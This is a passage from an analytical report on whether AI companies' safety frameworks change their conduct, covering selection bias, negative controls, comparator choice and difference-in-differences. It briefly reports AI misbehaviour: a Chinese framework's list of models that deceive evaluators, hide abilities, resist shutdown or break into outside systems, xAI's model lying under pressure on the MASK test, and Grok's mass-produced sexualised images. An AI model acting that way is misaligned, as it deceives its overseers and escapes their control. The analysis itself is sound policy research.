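An analyst who knew which companies were safety-minded could easily remove selection by comparing adopters with non-adopters within each group. Safety-minded adopters test 90% of releases and the one safety-minded non-adopter tests 80%. Among the other companies, the figures are 30% with a framework and 20% without. Both comparisons give the correct effect, 10 points. But when every safety-minded company adopts and no other company does, as in the bottom row, neither group has both adopters and non-adopters. More data on these ten companies could not then separate the effect of the framework from selection.

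The AI industry in 2023 and 2024 may have been close to that. The three companies that published the most research on extreme risks were also the first three to publish frameworks, and it is hard to name an equally worried developer of advanced models that chose not to write one.

### Sixteen companies and the White House commitments

The White House commitments give a rare view of how companies behaved before most of them had frameworks. Sixteen companies signed: seven in July 2023, eight that September, and Apple in July 2024. In 2025, researchers published scores for how well each company had kept the commitments.

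They broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company uses outside testers or limits which staff can reach its model weights. A company earned a point only if public evidence showed that it met the indicator. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 76%, and the whole team settled the rest. For indicators about a particular model, the team assessed the company's flagship at the end of 2024.

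| When the company signed | Companies | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | 7 | 69.0% |
| September 2023 | 8 | 44.6% |
| July 2024 | 1 (Apple) | 13.3% |

The average across all sixteen was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, followed by Anthropic at 80% and Google at 77%.

The extra time that earlier signers had to act explains little of the difference in scores between the first two groups. They signed two months apart, and both had at least 15 months before the end of 2024, so the two extra months seem unlikely to explain a 24-point gap. Inflection signed on the first day and scored 37%, below the average for the September group. Lack of time is a more plausible explanation for Apple, which had about five months.

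Money is a better explanation, though an incomplete one. Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta can afford large safety and policy teams, and all four scored at least 67%. Inflection lost most of its staff to Microsoft in 2024, which may explain why it fell behind the rest of its group. But Apple, one of the world's richest companies, came last, and NVIDIA scored only 50%. Anthropic is far smaller than either and scored well above both.

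The researchers suspected selection, meaning that the first group's business practices already fitted the commitments better. They noticed that the six highest scorers were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety. Members averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten companies. Four of the members founded the forum in July 2023, before any of them had a framework. However, the forum also publishes advice on carrying out such commitments, so joining may have raised members' scores as well as reflecting their attitudes.

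Signing early partly reflects how advanced a company's models were, as well as how careful the company was, because the White House approached the leading developers first. Several later signers, such as Adobe and Salesforce, mainly build products for business customers, and a promise to guard the weights of advanced models has little effect on a company without such models.

Sorting the sixteen companies by when they published a safety framework makes the scores more useful for studying frameworks. Only Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had published one by the end of 2024. Five others did so in 2025, and the remaining eight were not on METR's list at the end of that year.

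| Framework status | Companies | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Published by the end of 2024 | Anthropic, Google, OpenAI | 80% |
| Published in 2025 | Amazon, Cohere, Meta, Microsoft, NVIDIA | 60% |
| None by December 2025 | Adobe, Apple, IBM, Inflection, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI, Stability AI | 39% |

Companies that were about to publish frameworks already led those that weren't by 21 points. The frameworks didn't exist yet, so they can't have caused that lead. It is the closest thing in the public record to a direct measurement of selection, and it suggests that selection is large. The lead reflects more than culture, because the bottom group includes several companies that don't train advanced models. Four of the five later adopters had also signed the Seoul commitments in May 2024, so they may have been changing their practices while they drafted their frameworks.

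The further 20-point gap between early and later adopters could include a real effect of frameworks, but some of it is circular. For example, Anthropic earned a point for having a programme to detect insider threats, and the evidence was the security standard in its own framework. The researchers could score only what companies disclosed. Eleven of the sixteen got no points for protecting model weights, and some of those surely protect them without publishing the details.

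### Looking for a gap where frameworks are silent

Epidemiologists test for this kind of selection with a negative control, an outcome that the treatment can't affect. If the treated group still does better on that outcome, the two groups must differ in some other way. In 2006 Lisa Jackson and colleagues published a study of older members of an American health plan. Those who had received a flu vaccine were less than half as likely to die as those who hadn't, even in the weeks before flu season, when there was hardly any flu for the vaccine to prevent. The most likely explanation is that people who were already very ill were less likely to get vaccinated.

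To apply the test to AI developers, the analyst needs a practice that safety culture influences but frameworks don't cover. In the ten-company example, suppose that 80% of safety-minded companies' products meet a child protection standard, against 20% at the others, and that frameworks have no influence on this. Adopters would average 68% and non-adopters 32%. This 36-point gap equals the selection term, so subtracting it from the raw gap of 46 points leaves the true effect of 10 points.

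The subtraction gives the right answer only because culture affects child protection and testing equally. If culture mattered half as much for child protection, the control gap would be 18 points, and the analyst would estimate the effect of frameworks at 28. A control gap is therefore more reliable for detecting selection than for measuring its size.

The Future of Life Institute's evidence covers three practices that could serve as controls.

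| Practice | Early adopters | Late adopters | Non-adopters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of whistleblowing policy, average out of 10 | 5.6 | 2.9 | 0.3 |
| Companies that train on users' conversations by default | 3 of 3 | 2 of 2 | 4 of 4 |
| Companies with a reported case of mass-produced sexual images | 0 of 3 | 1 of 2 | 0 of 4 |

#### Whistleblowing

The five adopters lead the four non-adopters by 4.2 points out of 10 on whistleblowing policy, but this is weaker evidence of selection than it looks, because frameworks can also shape whistleblowing policies. Anthropic's whistleblowing policy exists specifically to let staff report breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The law differs between countries too. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to provide an anonymous reporting channel, while China has no comparable rules to protect whistleblowers.

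Part of this contamination can be removed by leaving out one of the institute's five scoring dimensions, which covers provisions specific to AI safety. Doing so lowers the adopters' lead to about 3.7. Adopters also have better ordinary provisions, such as protecting the identity of people who report misconduct, and a framework for severe risks is unlikely to have caused those. Company size and age may be a more likely cause, because Google and Meta are large public companies with long-established compliance departments.

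Written policies may also be a poor guide to culture, and adopters have no obvious lead over non-adopters in conduct. Meta's policy scored 4.7, yet Meta obtained an emergency arbitration ruling that bars a former director from promoting her memoir about the company, with a fine of $50,000 for each breach. Alibaba, a non-adopter, dismissed an employee in 2021 after she publicly accused her manager of sexual assault. The institute found no reported cases at DeepSeek, Z.ai or Mistral, which could mean either that no retaliation occurred or that it went unreported.

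#### Privacy

The pattern is different for privacy. All nine companies train their models on ordinary customers' conversations by default, and all but Alibaba let customers opt out. Anthropic was an exception until it changed its terms in August 2025. Its framework was in force at the time, and the company stayed at the top of the safety rankings afterwards. In the White House study, Anthropic got no credit for advancing privacy, while Apple, the lowest scorer overall, did.

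Other evidence on privacy is mixed. Researchers found a DeepSeek database open to anyone on the internet, with more than a million records that included users' chats. A Chinese government agency said Z.ai had collected more information than its users had authorised. But DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral publish the weights of their best models, so a hospital or law firm can run them on its own computers and share nothing with the developer.

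The absence of a clear privacy gap doesn't rule out selection, because privacy may be only weakly connected to the safety culture that leads companies to adopt frameworks. Someone who joins a company because they fear engineered pandemics may not care much about data protection, and user data is commercially valuable to every developer.

#### Sexual imagery

Researchers estimate that xAI's Grok produced about three million sexualised images in less than two weeks in early 2026, including some 23,000 that depicted children. xAI first blamed its users and then announced technical limits, but investigators found that people could still make such images in the separate Grok app. New Mexico's attorney general alleges in court filings that Meta's chief executive approved letting minors use chatbots for romantic conversations. Meta says the filings misrepresent its documents.

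Both cases involve late adopters, so the two late adopters have worse records on sexual content than the early adopters or the companies without a framework. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that every company with a framework has a stronger safety culture. But the companies' products also affect their records. Grok is built into X, a social network with a very large audience, while a company that makes no image generator can't have this kind of scandal. A comparison between companies that offer similar products to similar numbers of people would be fairer.

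The three practices provide only weak evidence of selection, and only among the early adopters. The gap is largest on whistleblowing, but frameworks and law contributed to that outcome. On practices that frameworks don't cover, the gap is smaller or absent.

### How a framework can build the culture

The most serious objection to correcting for a company's culture is that frameworks can also create culture. Under the selection argument, a company has its culture before it writes a framework.

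A framework creates jobs. Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Officer, and Meta is setting up a channel through which staff can report breaches of its framework to its Chief AI Officer and its Director of Alignment and Risk. People in such posts ask for budgets, hire colleagues and object when a launch date threatens a test. Other staff can cite the framework too. An engineer who thinks a release is premature can point to a public commitment instead of relying on her own judgment, which her manager may not share. According to the institute, the policies of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta explicitly protect staff who report violations of safety commitments. It found no such protection at the other five companies, including xAI. The four non-adopters have no published framework for an employee to cite.

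Over several years, a framework may also change who applies to work at a company. A biologist choosing between two developers could reasonably prefer the one that has promised to act on her results.

There is little direct evidence of how strong these effects are. Anthropic published seven papers on extreme risks in 2023 and 20 in 2025, while OpenAI's count rose from two to nine. One would expect such increases if frameworks built up research teams, but both companies also grew enormously in those years and would probably have published more anyway. Google DeepMind's count fell from 13 to nine over the same period, although it adopted a framework midway through.

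If frameworks do build culture, comparing companies with the same culture today removes part of the effect the analyst wants to measure. Suppose culture is scored from 0 to 100 and a company scoring zero tests 20% of its releases. Each point of culture adds 0.6 percentage points to the share it tests. A framework adds 4 percentage points directly, by requiring particular tests, and raises the culture score by 10.

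| Company | Culture in 2023 | Culture now | Releases tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopter | 50 | 60 | 60% |
| Non-adopter that matched it in 2023 | 50 | 50 | 50% |
| Non-adopter that matches it now | 60 | 60 | 56% |

The framework's true effect is 10 points, of which 4 come directly and 6 come through culture. Comparing the adopter with the company that had a similar safety culture in 2023 gives the correct 10. Comparing it with the company that has a similar culture now gives only 4. That company was more safety-minded from the start and the framework helped the adopter catch up, so the comparison leaves out the 6 points gained through culture. Statisticians call this mistake conditioning on a post-treatment variable.

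The negative-control test can go wrong for the same reason. If the culture that a framework builds also improves child protection by 6 points among the adopters in the ten-company example, the control gap grows from 36 to 42. Subtracting it from 46 leaves 4 points instead of 10. An analyst might attribute the larger control gap to stronger selection when the frameworks had caused the increase.

It is therefore better to measure a company's culture as it was before it adopted its framework. Outsiders can see its legal structure, research output, outside testing and membership of the Frontier Model Forum. For the companies that adopted in 2025, more than a year of this history comes after Anthropic published the first framework, and for Google DeepMind about eight months does. But xAI, Mistral and DeepSeek have almost no history before 2023. A company may also start to change while drafting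 its framework, so the months just before publication are not a reliable record of its earlier culture. The institute warns that its focus on practices it can document may undervalue safety culture, which is hard to observe at any time.

When careful companies are more likely to adopt frameworks and frameworks also improve culture, the raw gap between adopters and non-adopters overstates the effect of frameworks, while a comparison that adjusts for current culture tends to understate it. In the ten-company example, these two estimates are 46 and 4. The true effect of 10 lies between them, but it could not be worked out from the two estimates alone.

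### Companies that adopt to repair a reputation

A company can also publish a framework because people distrust it. Customers, regulators and potential recruits may ask why it has no safety policy when its rivals do, and writing one costs less than hiring a safety team. Adoption would then be a sign of weak safety culture, and selection would shrink the raw gap between companies with and without frameworks instead of widening it.

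Reversing the ten-company example shows how misleading this could be. Suppose four of the five less careful companies adopt frameworks and only one of the safety-minded ones does. With the same testing rates as before, the adopters average (90 + 4 × 30) ÷ 5, or 42%, and the non-adopters (4 × 80 + 20) ÷ 5, or 68%. The raw gap is minus 26 points, so frameworks would seem to make companies less careful, even though each one adds 10 points to its company's testing rate.

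xAI's conduct fits this pattern better than that of any other adopter. Its first draft consisted largely of placeholders, Gallagher reports, and the complete version arrived six months after the company's own deadline. In it, xAI said it would not deploy a model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of whether a model contradicts what it believes when someone puts it under pressure. A week later it released a coding model, Grok Code Fast 1, that scored 71.9%. xAI argued that the threshold did not apply to a model designed for coding. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49%.

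Nobody outside xAI can know why it published the document. It may have wanted to improve its reputation or honour its Seoul pledge, or it may have fully intended to follow the document and then failed to organise itself to do so. These possibilities still affect how to read its grades. xAI scored 0.65 in the expert index, only 0.01 above the average for companies without frameworks. If it would have scored 0.4 without a framework, its framework raised its score by 0.25, even though the comparison with that average suggests almost no effect.

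The wording of a framework can also mislead in the other direction. Just before Senate Bill 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate document to comply with it. According to Gallagher, this document defines levels of risk but attaches no binding safeguards to them, while the detailed commitments stay in the voluntary policy, which the law does not cover. If the company with the best safety grades promises less when a promise is enforceable, another careful company might prefer to promise nothing in public. An analyst would count that company as a non-adopter, and its good conduct would make frameworks look less effective than they are.

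## Choosing which companies to compare

Selection biases the comparison less if the analyst compares each adopter with companies that resembled it before it adopted a framework, instead of with every company that has no framework. The ideal comparator would match the adopter in everything that affects safety practice except the framework. Its score would equal A₀, the score the adopter would have had without a framework, so the selection term would be zero.

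Snow found thousands of nearly identical pairs of households because neighbours on one street bought water from different companies. There are hardly any such pairs among AI developers. Of the nine companies in the Future of Life Institute's 2026 index, the five American-owned ones have all published frameworks, and the three from China and the one from France have not. No statistical adjustment to those nine can therefore separate the effect of a framework from the effect of a company's country. Some developers elsewhere have adopted frameworks, including Naver in South Korea, G42 in the United Arab Emirates and Cohere in Canada, but their models don't rival the leading American ones. The analyst has to accept comparators that differ from adopters in some ways, and choose those whose differences matter least to the question.

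### Four candidates

National law can require testing or disclosure even from companies without a framework. Companies that release open weights are limited in the safeguards they can apply. Whether capability thresholds apply depends on how capable a company's models are, and its size and revenue determine how much testing it can afford.

| | Country and law | Weights | Ability of best models | Size and revenue |
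|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early adopters | American-owned; California and EU rules | Mostly closed | The most advanced | From Anthropic, founded in 2021, to Google |
| xAI | Same as the early adopters | Closed for its newest models | Close to the leaders | Much less AI revenue than OpenAI or Anthropic |
| Meta | Same as the early adopters | Open for Llama, mixed since 2026 | Well behind in 2025, closer in 2026 | About $200 billion in 2025, nearly all from advertising |
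| Mistral | France; EU rules | Mostly open | Behind the leaders | Far smaller than any early adopter |
| Chinese developers | China; state testing of content | Mostly open | Six to seven months behind | From start-ups such as Z.ai to Alibaba |

Meta is more like Google than like Anthropic or OpenAI. Both are large, long-established public companies that earn most of their revenue from advertising, and Google DeepMind published its framework less than a year before Meta did. The main difference is that Meta released the weights of its Llama models, while Google did not release those of Gemini. Between the last two editions of the Future of Life Institute's index, Meta rose from sixth to fourth place and xAI fell from fourth to seventh, so a result that relies on either company depends on which edition is used.

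Legal requirements are hard to separate from company size, because California's Senate Bill 53 requires a framework only from developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), a report by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, gives Z.ai's 2025 revenue as $105 million, so the law would not require a framework from Z.ai even if it were based in California. European law does little to separate European companies from others, because the AI Act covers any developer that offers a model in the EU. The same AI Office oversees OpenAI and Mistral, yet Mistral came last in the index.

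### What Chinese rules require

Chinese developers make up the largest group without frameworks, but they face outside requirements. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment told ChinaTalk that before releasing a model, a developer must submit a set of tests to the Cyberspace Administration of China and give officials access to test the model themselves. The regulator has not usually asked for the weights. Sheehan said the tests are mostly political and social and, under the rules as written, don't cover cyberattacks.

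SemiAnalysis concluded that no Chinese rule bases a company's duties on a model's capabilities or the computing power used to train it, so a company can comply without running any dangerous-capability evaluations.

The latest official text mostly supports that conclusion. On 14 September 2026, as 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) reported, the national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, published a new version of China's governance framework under the regulator's guidance. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) makes innovation and development the first priority. It grades risks by where people use a system, how intelligent it is and how widely people use it. Intelligence is close to what Western frameworks call capability, but it is one factor of three, so a very capable model with few users might receive a lower grade than a less capable one that millions use. By contrast,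 Anthropic's threshold for chemical and biological weapons depends on capability alone.

The document also appears not to be binding. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) said version 2.0 was not a binding regulation, though it might preview technical standards and possibly laws. OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고*, a South Korean commentary, says the framework feeds into national standards, which feed into rules for each industry and then into companies' own grading of risks. Version 3.0 sets out five grades. SemiAnalysis's description may therefore go out of date, but in autumn 2026 Chinese developers still did not have to change anything in response to the framework.

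Chinese officials acknowledge part of the gap. In 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), Wang Zhiwei, an official at a technical centre under the regulator, says professionals urgently need to test regularly for poisoned training data and back doors in open-source components, and to test the strength of safety guardrails. A researcher at a state institute says the intended system combines companies' own assessments, third-party checks and spot checks by regulators.

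### Whether China ignores severe risks

A lack of duties does not mean that China is unconcerned about AI risk. In Trivium China's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*, Kendra Schaefer, who leads the consultancy's technology policy research, argues that Beijing takes AI risk seriously but will not accept that its own progress is the problem. A foreign ministry spokesman, quoted in ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026), said that China gives equal weight to development and security.

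Official statements of concern are easy to make, but version 3.0 names specific dangers that Western frameworks also cover. It describes models that deceive their evaluators, hide their real abilities, resist being shut down or break into outside systems during tests, and it calls for research into shared rules on catastrophic risk. It also lists dangers that no American framework would include, such as foreign export controls that cut off the supply of chips. According to OhmyNews, China regulates what AI does, while American debate focuses on how powerful a model is.

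ITHome's *《中国人工智能安全承诺框架》发布* (2025) reported that in July 2025 the state research institute CAICT and its partners launched safety commitments for Chinese companies. The commitments extended a December 2024 industry pledge to cover risks from the most advanced models, and CAICT said it would work with signatories on disclosure and testing.

Chinese developers are thus a comparison group under a different treatment. If OpenAI's models produce less harmful content than Alibaba's, the difference reflects how OpenAI's framework compares with state-required testing. For biological weapons, which the required tests barely cover, Chinese developers are closer to a group with no policy. Sheehan said that a recent regulatory campaign had led MiniMax to add safeguards against generating malicious code, and he expects the regulator to add hacking tests to the required set. For hacking, releases from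 before that campaign therefore make a cleaner comparison than later ones.

Chinese developers do have one advantage as comparators. No major Chinese developer has published a framework, so the lack of one is weak evidence about any one company's culture. It is stronger evidence about an American company that published none in 2024, because that company was declining to do what its most safety-minded rivals had done.

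### Matching by ability instead of date

A capability threshold affects a company only if its models come near it. Even the strictest framework would not require extra protection for a model too weak to help anyone make a pathogen, so a developer is not being negligent if it releases such a model without that protection.

Chinese models reach each capability level later than American ones. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* cites an average lag of about seven months, measured by the research group Epoch AI. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* puts it at six and a half. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, gives six to seven months in late November 2026 and reports that the lag may widen to nine. These figures depend on public release dates. ChinaTalk adds two months to the American lead because OpenAI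 and Anthropic often keep their best models in-house for months, while Chinese developers tend to rush to release theirs.

A lag of that size can create a gap in safety practice by itself. In the invented example below, the adopter's framework has no effect, and both developers restrict access to any model that scores 150 or more on a test of ability. Both developers' scores rise by 2 points a month, but the non-adopter is six months, or 12 points, behind.

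| Release | Adopter's score | Restricted? | Non-adopter's score | Restricted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 144 | No | 132 | No |
| April | 150 | Yes | 138 | No |
| July | 156 | Yes | 144 | No |
| October | 162 | Yes | 150 | Yes |

Over the same year, the adopter restricted 75% of its models and the non-adopter restricted 25%. The gap disappears when models with equal scores are compared. The adopter's January model matches the non-adopter's July model, and neither company restricted its model. The adopter's April model matches the non-adopter's October model, and both companies restricted theirs.

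Matching by ability excludes the adopter's July and October models because the non-adopter has no comparable ones. These are the adopter's most dangerous models, so its framework should matter most for them. The non-adopter also reaches a given score later. By then it can copy safeguards that adopters have described in public, which would make the framework's effect look too small. It may also see less need for caution because similar models are already on sale, which would make the effect look too large.

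The analyst also needs a rule for how close two scores must be. CAISI places models on a common scale by estimating each model's ability and each task's difficulty together. On that scale, a lead of *D* points multiplies the odds of solving a task by

**10^(D/400)**

A model that leads another by 400 points has ten times the odds of solving a task, and one that leads by 50 points has 1.33 times the odds. If the weaker model solves half the tasks, a model 50 points better solves about 57%, and one 100 points better solves about 64%. An analyst might accept pairs whose models are within 50 points of each other, and should set that limit before looking at the companies' conduct.

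Which company is the closest match for a developer can depend on the test used. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* reports that CAISI found DeepSeek V4 Pro about level with GPT-5, a model eight months older, whereas DeepSeek compared its model with the much newer Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. The article suggests CAISI may have a political agenda, but the UK's AI Security Institute reached a broadly similar result, at least on hacking. It ran 70 narrow cyber tests and placed the DeepSeek model between GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, according to Clark (2026) in *Import AI 465*.

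Public benchmarks are especially unreliable for matching. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, CAISI gave Z.ai's GLM-5.2 91.4% and Claude Opus 4.8 90.9%, close enough that they would be matched. On PortBench, CAISI's unpublished test of rewriting software in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% and Opus 4.8 scored 60.7%. Nearly every strong model does well on GPQA Diamond, so it no longer separates them, and developers can't train on PortBench because they have never seen it.

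### GLM-5.2 and GPT-5.2

Z.ai, which has no published framework, released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. CAISI judged its overall ability similar to that of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025 while its own framework was in force. The six months between the releases fit the usual lag.

| What the developer published | Z.ai on GLM-5.2 | OpenAI on GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ability at ordinary tasks | Benchmark results, including coding | Benchmark results, including coding |
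| Ability to hack | No benchmark results | Test results in the system card |
| Resistance to hijacking of agents | No benchmark results | Test results in the system card |
| Safeguards against misuse | No benchmark results | Test results, with added protections for biology and chemistry |

Z.ai's silence on hacking is hard to explain by the model's weakness. CAISI and the British institute both found GLM-5.2's cyber ability similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. Open weights don't explain the silence either, since a company that gives away a model can still publish test results. The remaining explanations include differences in safety frameworks, Chinese law and politics, and Z.ai's size. Z.ai had also signed the Seoul commitments, so signing them was not enough to ensure that a company published these results.

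Results from outside tests were mixed. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious cyber requests, and none of the publicly available hijacking attacks that CAISI tried worked. But it refused none of the ten tasks that required it to develop working attacks on software, and it answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models in the comparison, which did not include GPT-5.2. An analyst who wants to compare behaviour as well as disclosure should pair GLM-5.2 with Opus 4.6 on hacking, because CAISI tested the safeguards of both.

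Companies matched by their models' ability can still differ greatly in resources. 80,000 Hours estimates that China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do, presumably counting only their AI businesses. The ChinaTalk article cites an estimate that the leading American developers have about 16 times as much computing power as Chinese developers, which should put them 13 months ahead. According to the same estimate, Chinese developers make up half of that lead through distillation, which means training on the outputs of American models. Distillation can give a company's models dangerous abilities before the company can afford a team to test for them.

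Z.ai's staged release of its next model, GLM-5.3, fits what the non-adopter does in the invented example, whatever the company's reasons. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that, by Z.ai's own figures, the model beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a test of finding known software vulnerabilities.

### Safeguards that stay behind on the server

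Many of the safeguards in Western frameworks run on the developer's own computers, so they don't travel with downloaded weights.

| Safeguard | Closed model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | Possible | Possible |
| Training the model to refuse | Possible | Possible, but users can undo it |
| Filters on requests and answers | Possible | Only on the developer's own service |
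| Banning abusive accounts | Possible | Only on the developer's own service |
| Repairing a model after release | Possible | Not for copies already downloaded |
| Protecting weights from theft | Possible | Only until publication |

The Chinese framework makes the same point, warning that people can remove or bypass an open model's safety mechanisms and that the developer cannot update every copy. It also criticizes closed models because outsiders struggle to audit their safeguards. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* quotes the British institute's warning that the growing hacking ability of open models creates "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse".

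In China, publishing weights is a political choice as well as a commercial one. Schaefer describes open models as a geopolitical position for the country, and she says that about 70% of the adapted models on Hugging Face now build on Chinese ones. Openness is a confounder because companies without frameworks are more likely to publish weights, which limits the safeguards they can apply. But a framework could also lead a company to keep a dangerous model closed. Meta published a framework in 2025 and released a closed flagship, Muse Spark, in 2026. If the framework influenced that decision, comparing closed models only with each other would hide part of its effect.

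Open developers are most fairly compared on outcomes they fully control: what they test, what they publish and how long they hold back the weights. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and scheduled the release of its weights for no later than 27 July. That left at most eleven days, which is little time to act on a worrying result. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found the model significantly weaker than the latest leading models at hacking. Mistral allowed more than three weeks for outside testing of Large 4, which suggests that an open developer without a public framework can build in a meaningful delay.

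Some adopters publish open models. OpenAI released the weights of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. Before the release, its researchers trained the model further to make it as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking, as an attacker might, and concluded that it stayed below the company's High threshold. Alibaba and Z.ai released open models the same summer. Comparing the tests behind these releases would hold openness and date nearly constant, though OpenAI has far more money and staff. NVIDIA's Nemotron models could also be used. Mistral is better compared with OpenAI's or NVIDIA's open models than with GPT or Claude.

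### Which pairing suits which question

No single comparator serves every purpose, because each pairing leaves a different trait unmatched.

| Question | Least bad pairing | What still differs |
|---|---|---|
| Does a demanding framework achieve more than a thin one? | Early adopters and xAI | Culture and ownership |
| Does adopting earlier change a large company's conduct? | Google DeepMind and Meta, from May 2024 until Meta published | Open weights at Meta |
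| Do frameworks lead to more testing of open models? | Open models from OpenAI or NVIDIA and those from Mistral or Chinese developers | Country and size |
| Do developers without frameworks publish less about equally able models? | GLM-5.2 and GPT-5.2 | Law, size, openness and release date |

xAI deserves most attention because it is the nearest match to the early adopters. It works under the same American laws, recruits from the same pool of engineers and sells a similar closed chatbot. Its founder has also professed the concern that supposedly leads companies to write frameworks. Elon Musk helped to found OpenAI and signed an open letter in March 2023 calling for a pause in the training of the most powerful models. If beliefs about AI risk were enough to produce careful conduct, xAI should look much like its rivals.

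In the 2026 index's expert grades, the early adopters lead xAI by 1.67 points, almost exactly their lead over the four companies without frameworks. Those four are Chinese or French, whereas xAI is American and keeps its best weights closed, which suggests that country and openness explain little of the difference. With Meta as the comparator, the gap falls to 1.00. But xAI and three of the four companies without frameworks did not answer the institute's survey, which may have lowered their grades.

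xAI cannot show what a company does without a safety framework, because it has had a final one, though thin, since August 2025. Only its releases before then come close, and the order of those events needs separate treatment. Musk's control is another problem, because any difference between xAI and its rivals may come from the decisions of one unusual owner, and there is no second company like it to check against. The match on professed beliefs may also be superficial, and xAI is too young to have a record that could test it.

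For these reasons, xAI is most useful for testing whether strong frameworks achieve more than weak ones. The 1.67 points are an upper limit on how much more they achieve only if xAI's culture was no better than its rivals' before any of them wrote a framework. An analyst who called xAI a non-adopter would present a comparison between strong and weak frameworks as evidence about the effect of having any framework.

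## Using the timing of adoption

Comparing a developer with itself before and after it adopts a framework holds most of its other traits constant, whereas no other developer matches Anthropic in everything except its framework. xAI, for example, published its final framework during 2025, while its owner, home country and line of business stayed the same, so those traits cannot explain a change in its conduct that year. Industry-wide events, such as the arrival of more capable models, could explain such a change, and a comparison with companies without frameworks over the same period helps to show how much those events mattered. The method that combines the two comparisons is called difference-in-differences.

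### The formula and its assumption

The analyst measures safety practice in both groups at two dates, one before the adopters publish and one after:

**estimated effect = (adopters after − adopters before) − (non-adopters after − non-adopters before)**

Suppose an adopter scores 50 out of 100 before its framework and 70 afterwards, while a non-adopter goes from 20 to 30. The gap at the end is 40 points, but the adopter rose by 20 points and the non-adopter by 10, so the framework's estimated effect is 10 points. Comparing the changes removes the adopter's initial 30-point lead, whether it came from culture, money or anything else.

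The answer is right only if the adopter would also have risen by 10 points without a framework. Economists call this the parallel trends assumption. It fills in the score nobody can observe, A₀, as 50 + 10, or 60. If the two companies would have moved differently, the estimate is off by the difference:

**estimated effect = true effect + (adopters' change without frameworks − non-adopters' change without frameworks)**

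The error in this comparison is the difference in how much the two groups would have changed without safety frameworks. It is often smaller than the error in the raw gap, which is the difference in the outcomes the groups would have had without frameworks, because companies that start far apart can still change by similar amounts.

A change in culture can break the assumption. Suppose the adopter hires a new head of AI in the same year, and she would have raised its testing score by 6 points with or without a framework. The adopter ends on 76 and the estimate becomes 16, which is 6 points too high. If she joined because of the framework, the 6 points are part of its effect and 16 is correct. The scores are the same in both cases, so they can't be used to tell which one happened.

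Even a company culture that stays the same can bias the estimate, because it affects how the company reacts to events. When models become good at finding software vulnerabilities, a careful company might add 8 points of testing and a careless one 3. If the careful company happened to publish a framework that year, the calculation would count the extra 5 points as an effect of the framework. This is probably the method's most serious weakness when applied to AI developers, because their models have gained dangerous abilities so quickly.

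Early preparation biases the result in the other direction. If a company makes 4 of its 10 points of improvement while still drafting its framework, its "before" score is too high and the estimate falls to 6.

### The order of events at xAI

xAI is the best-documented late adopter, and its dates show how hard it can be to say when "before" ends.

| Date | What xAI did |
|---|---|
| 21 May 2024 | Signed the Seoul commitments |
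| 10 February 2025 | Published a draft framework |
| 10 May 2025 | Missed its own deadline for the final version |
| July 2025 | Released Grok 4 without a model card |
| 20 August 2025 | Published the final framework and a card for Grok 4 |
| 17 November 2025 | Released Grok 4.1 with a card |
| 31 December 2025 | Published a new framework under a new name |
| 30 June 2026 | Revised the new framework |

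In the draft, xAI (2025) limited its plans to future models "not currently in development" and said that it would release an update within three months. Çelebi (2025), in *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline so what now*, cited the watchdog group The Midas Project in reporting that xAI had missed this deadline. xAI has not said whether Grok 4 was already in development in February. If it was, the draft did not apply to it, and its cyber test scores did not break xAI's commitments, even though they exceeded the draft's thresholds. Either way, Grok 4 belongs in the "before" period.

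After adopting its framework, xAI improved on one simple outcome, whether a company publishes a model card on launch day. It published Grok 4's card about six weeks after launch and Grok 4.1's on launch day. According to the Future of Life Institute, xAI reported results for biology, chemistry and hacking in the Grok 4.1 card and compared them with other models' results. DeepSeek and Z.ai made no such change, and released V3.2 and GLM-5.2 without comparable results. xAI went from 0 to 1 launch-day cards while the others stayed at 0, so the estimated effect is one card, based on one xAI release before the framework and one after.

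Google went through a similar change in 2025 without adopting a new framework. It was late with its model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro in the spring, then published a separate report on Gemini 3 Pro under a framework it had first issued in 2024. Something besides adoption probably led developers to publish more. One possible cause is the EU's obligations for developers of general-purpose models, which began to apply in August 2025. xAI has signed the safety chapter of the accompanying code of practice.

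The Grok 4.1 card was also thin. xAI did not assign the model a risk level or publish data on whether the model could automate AI research. One of the institute's reviewers called the assessment full of "gaping holes".

xAI's record in 2026, including the scandal over Grok's sexualised images and its models' poor results in FAR.AI's and Gray Swan's tests, gives little sign of a lasting improvement. Both series of tests began after xAI had adopted its framework, however, so neither can show whether its models had been better or worse before.

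### The order of events at Meta

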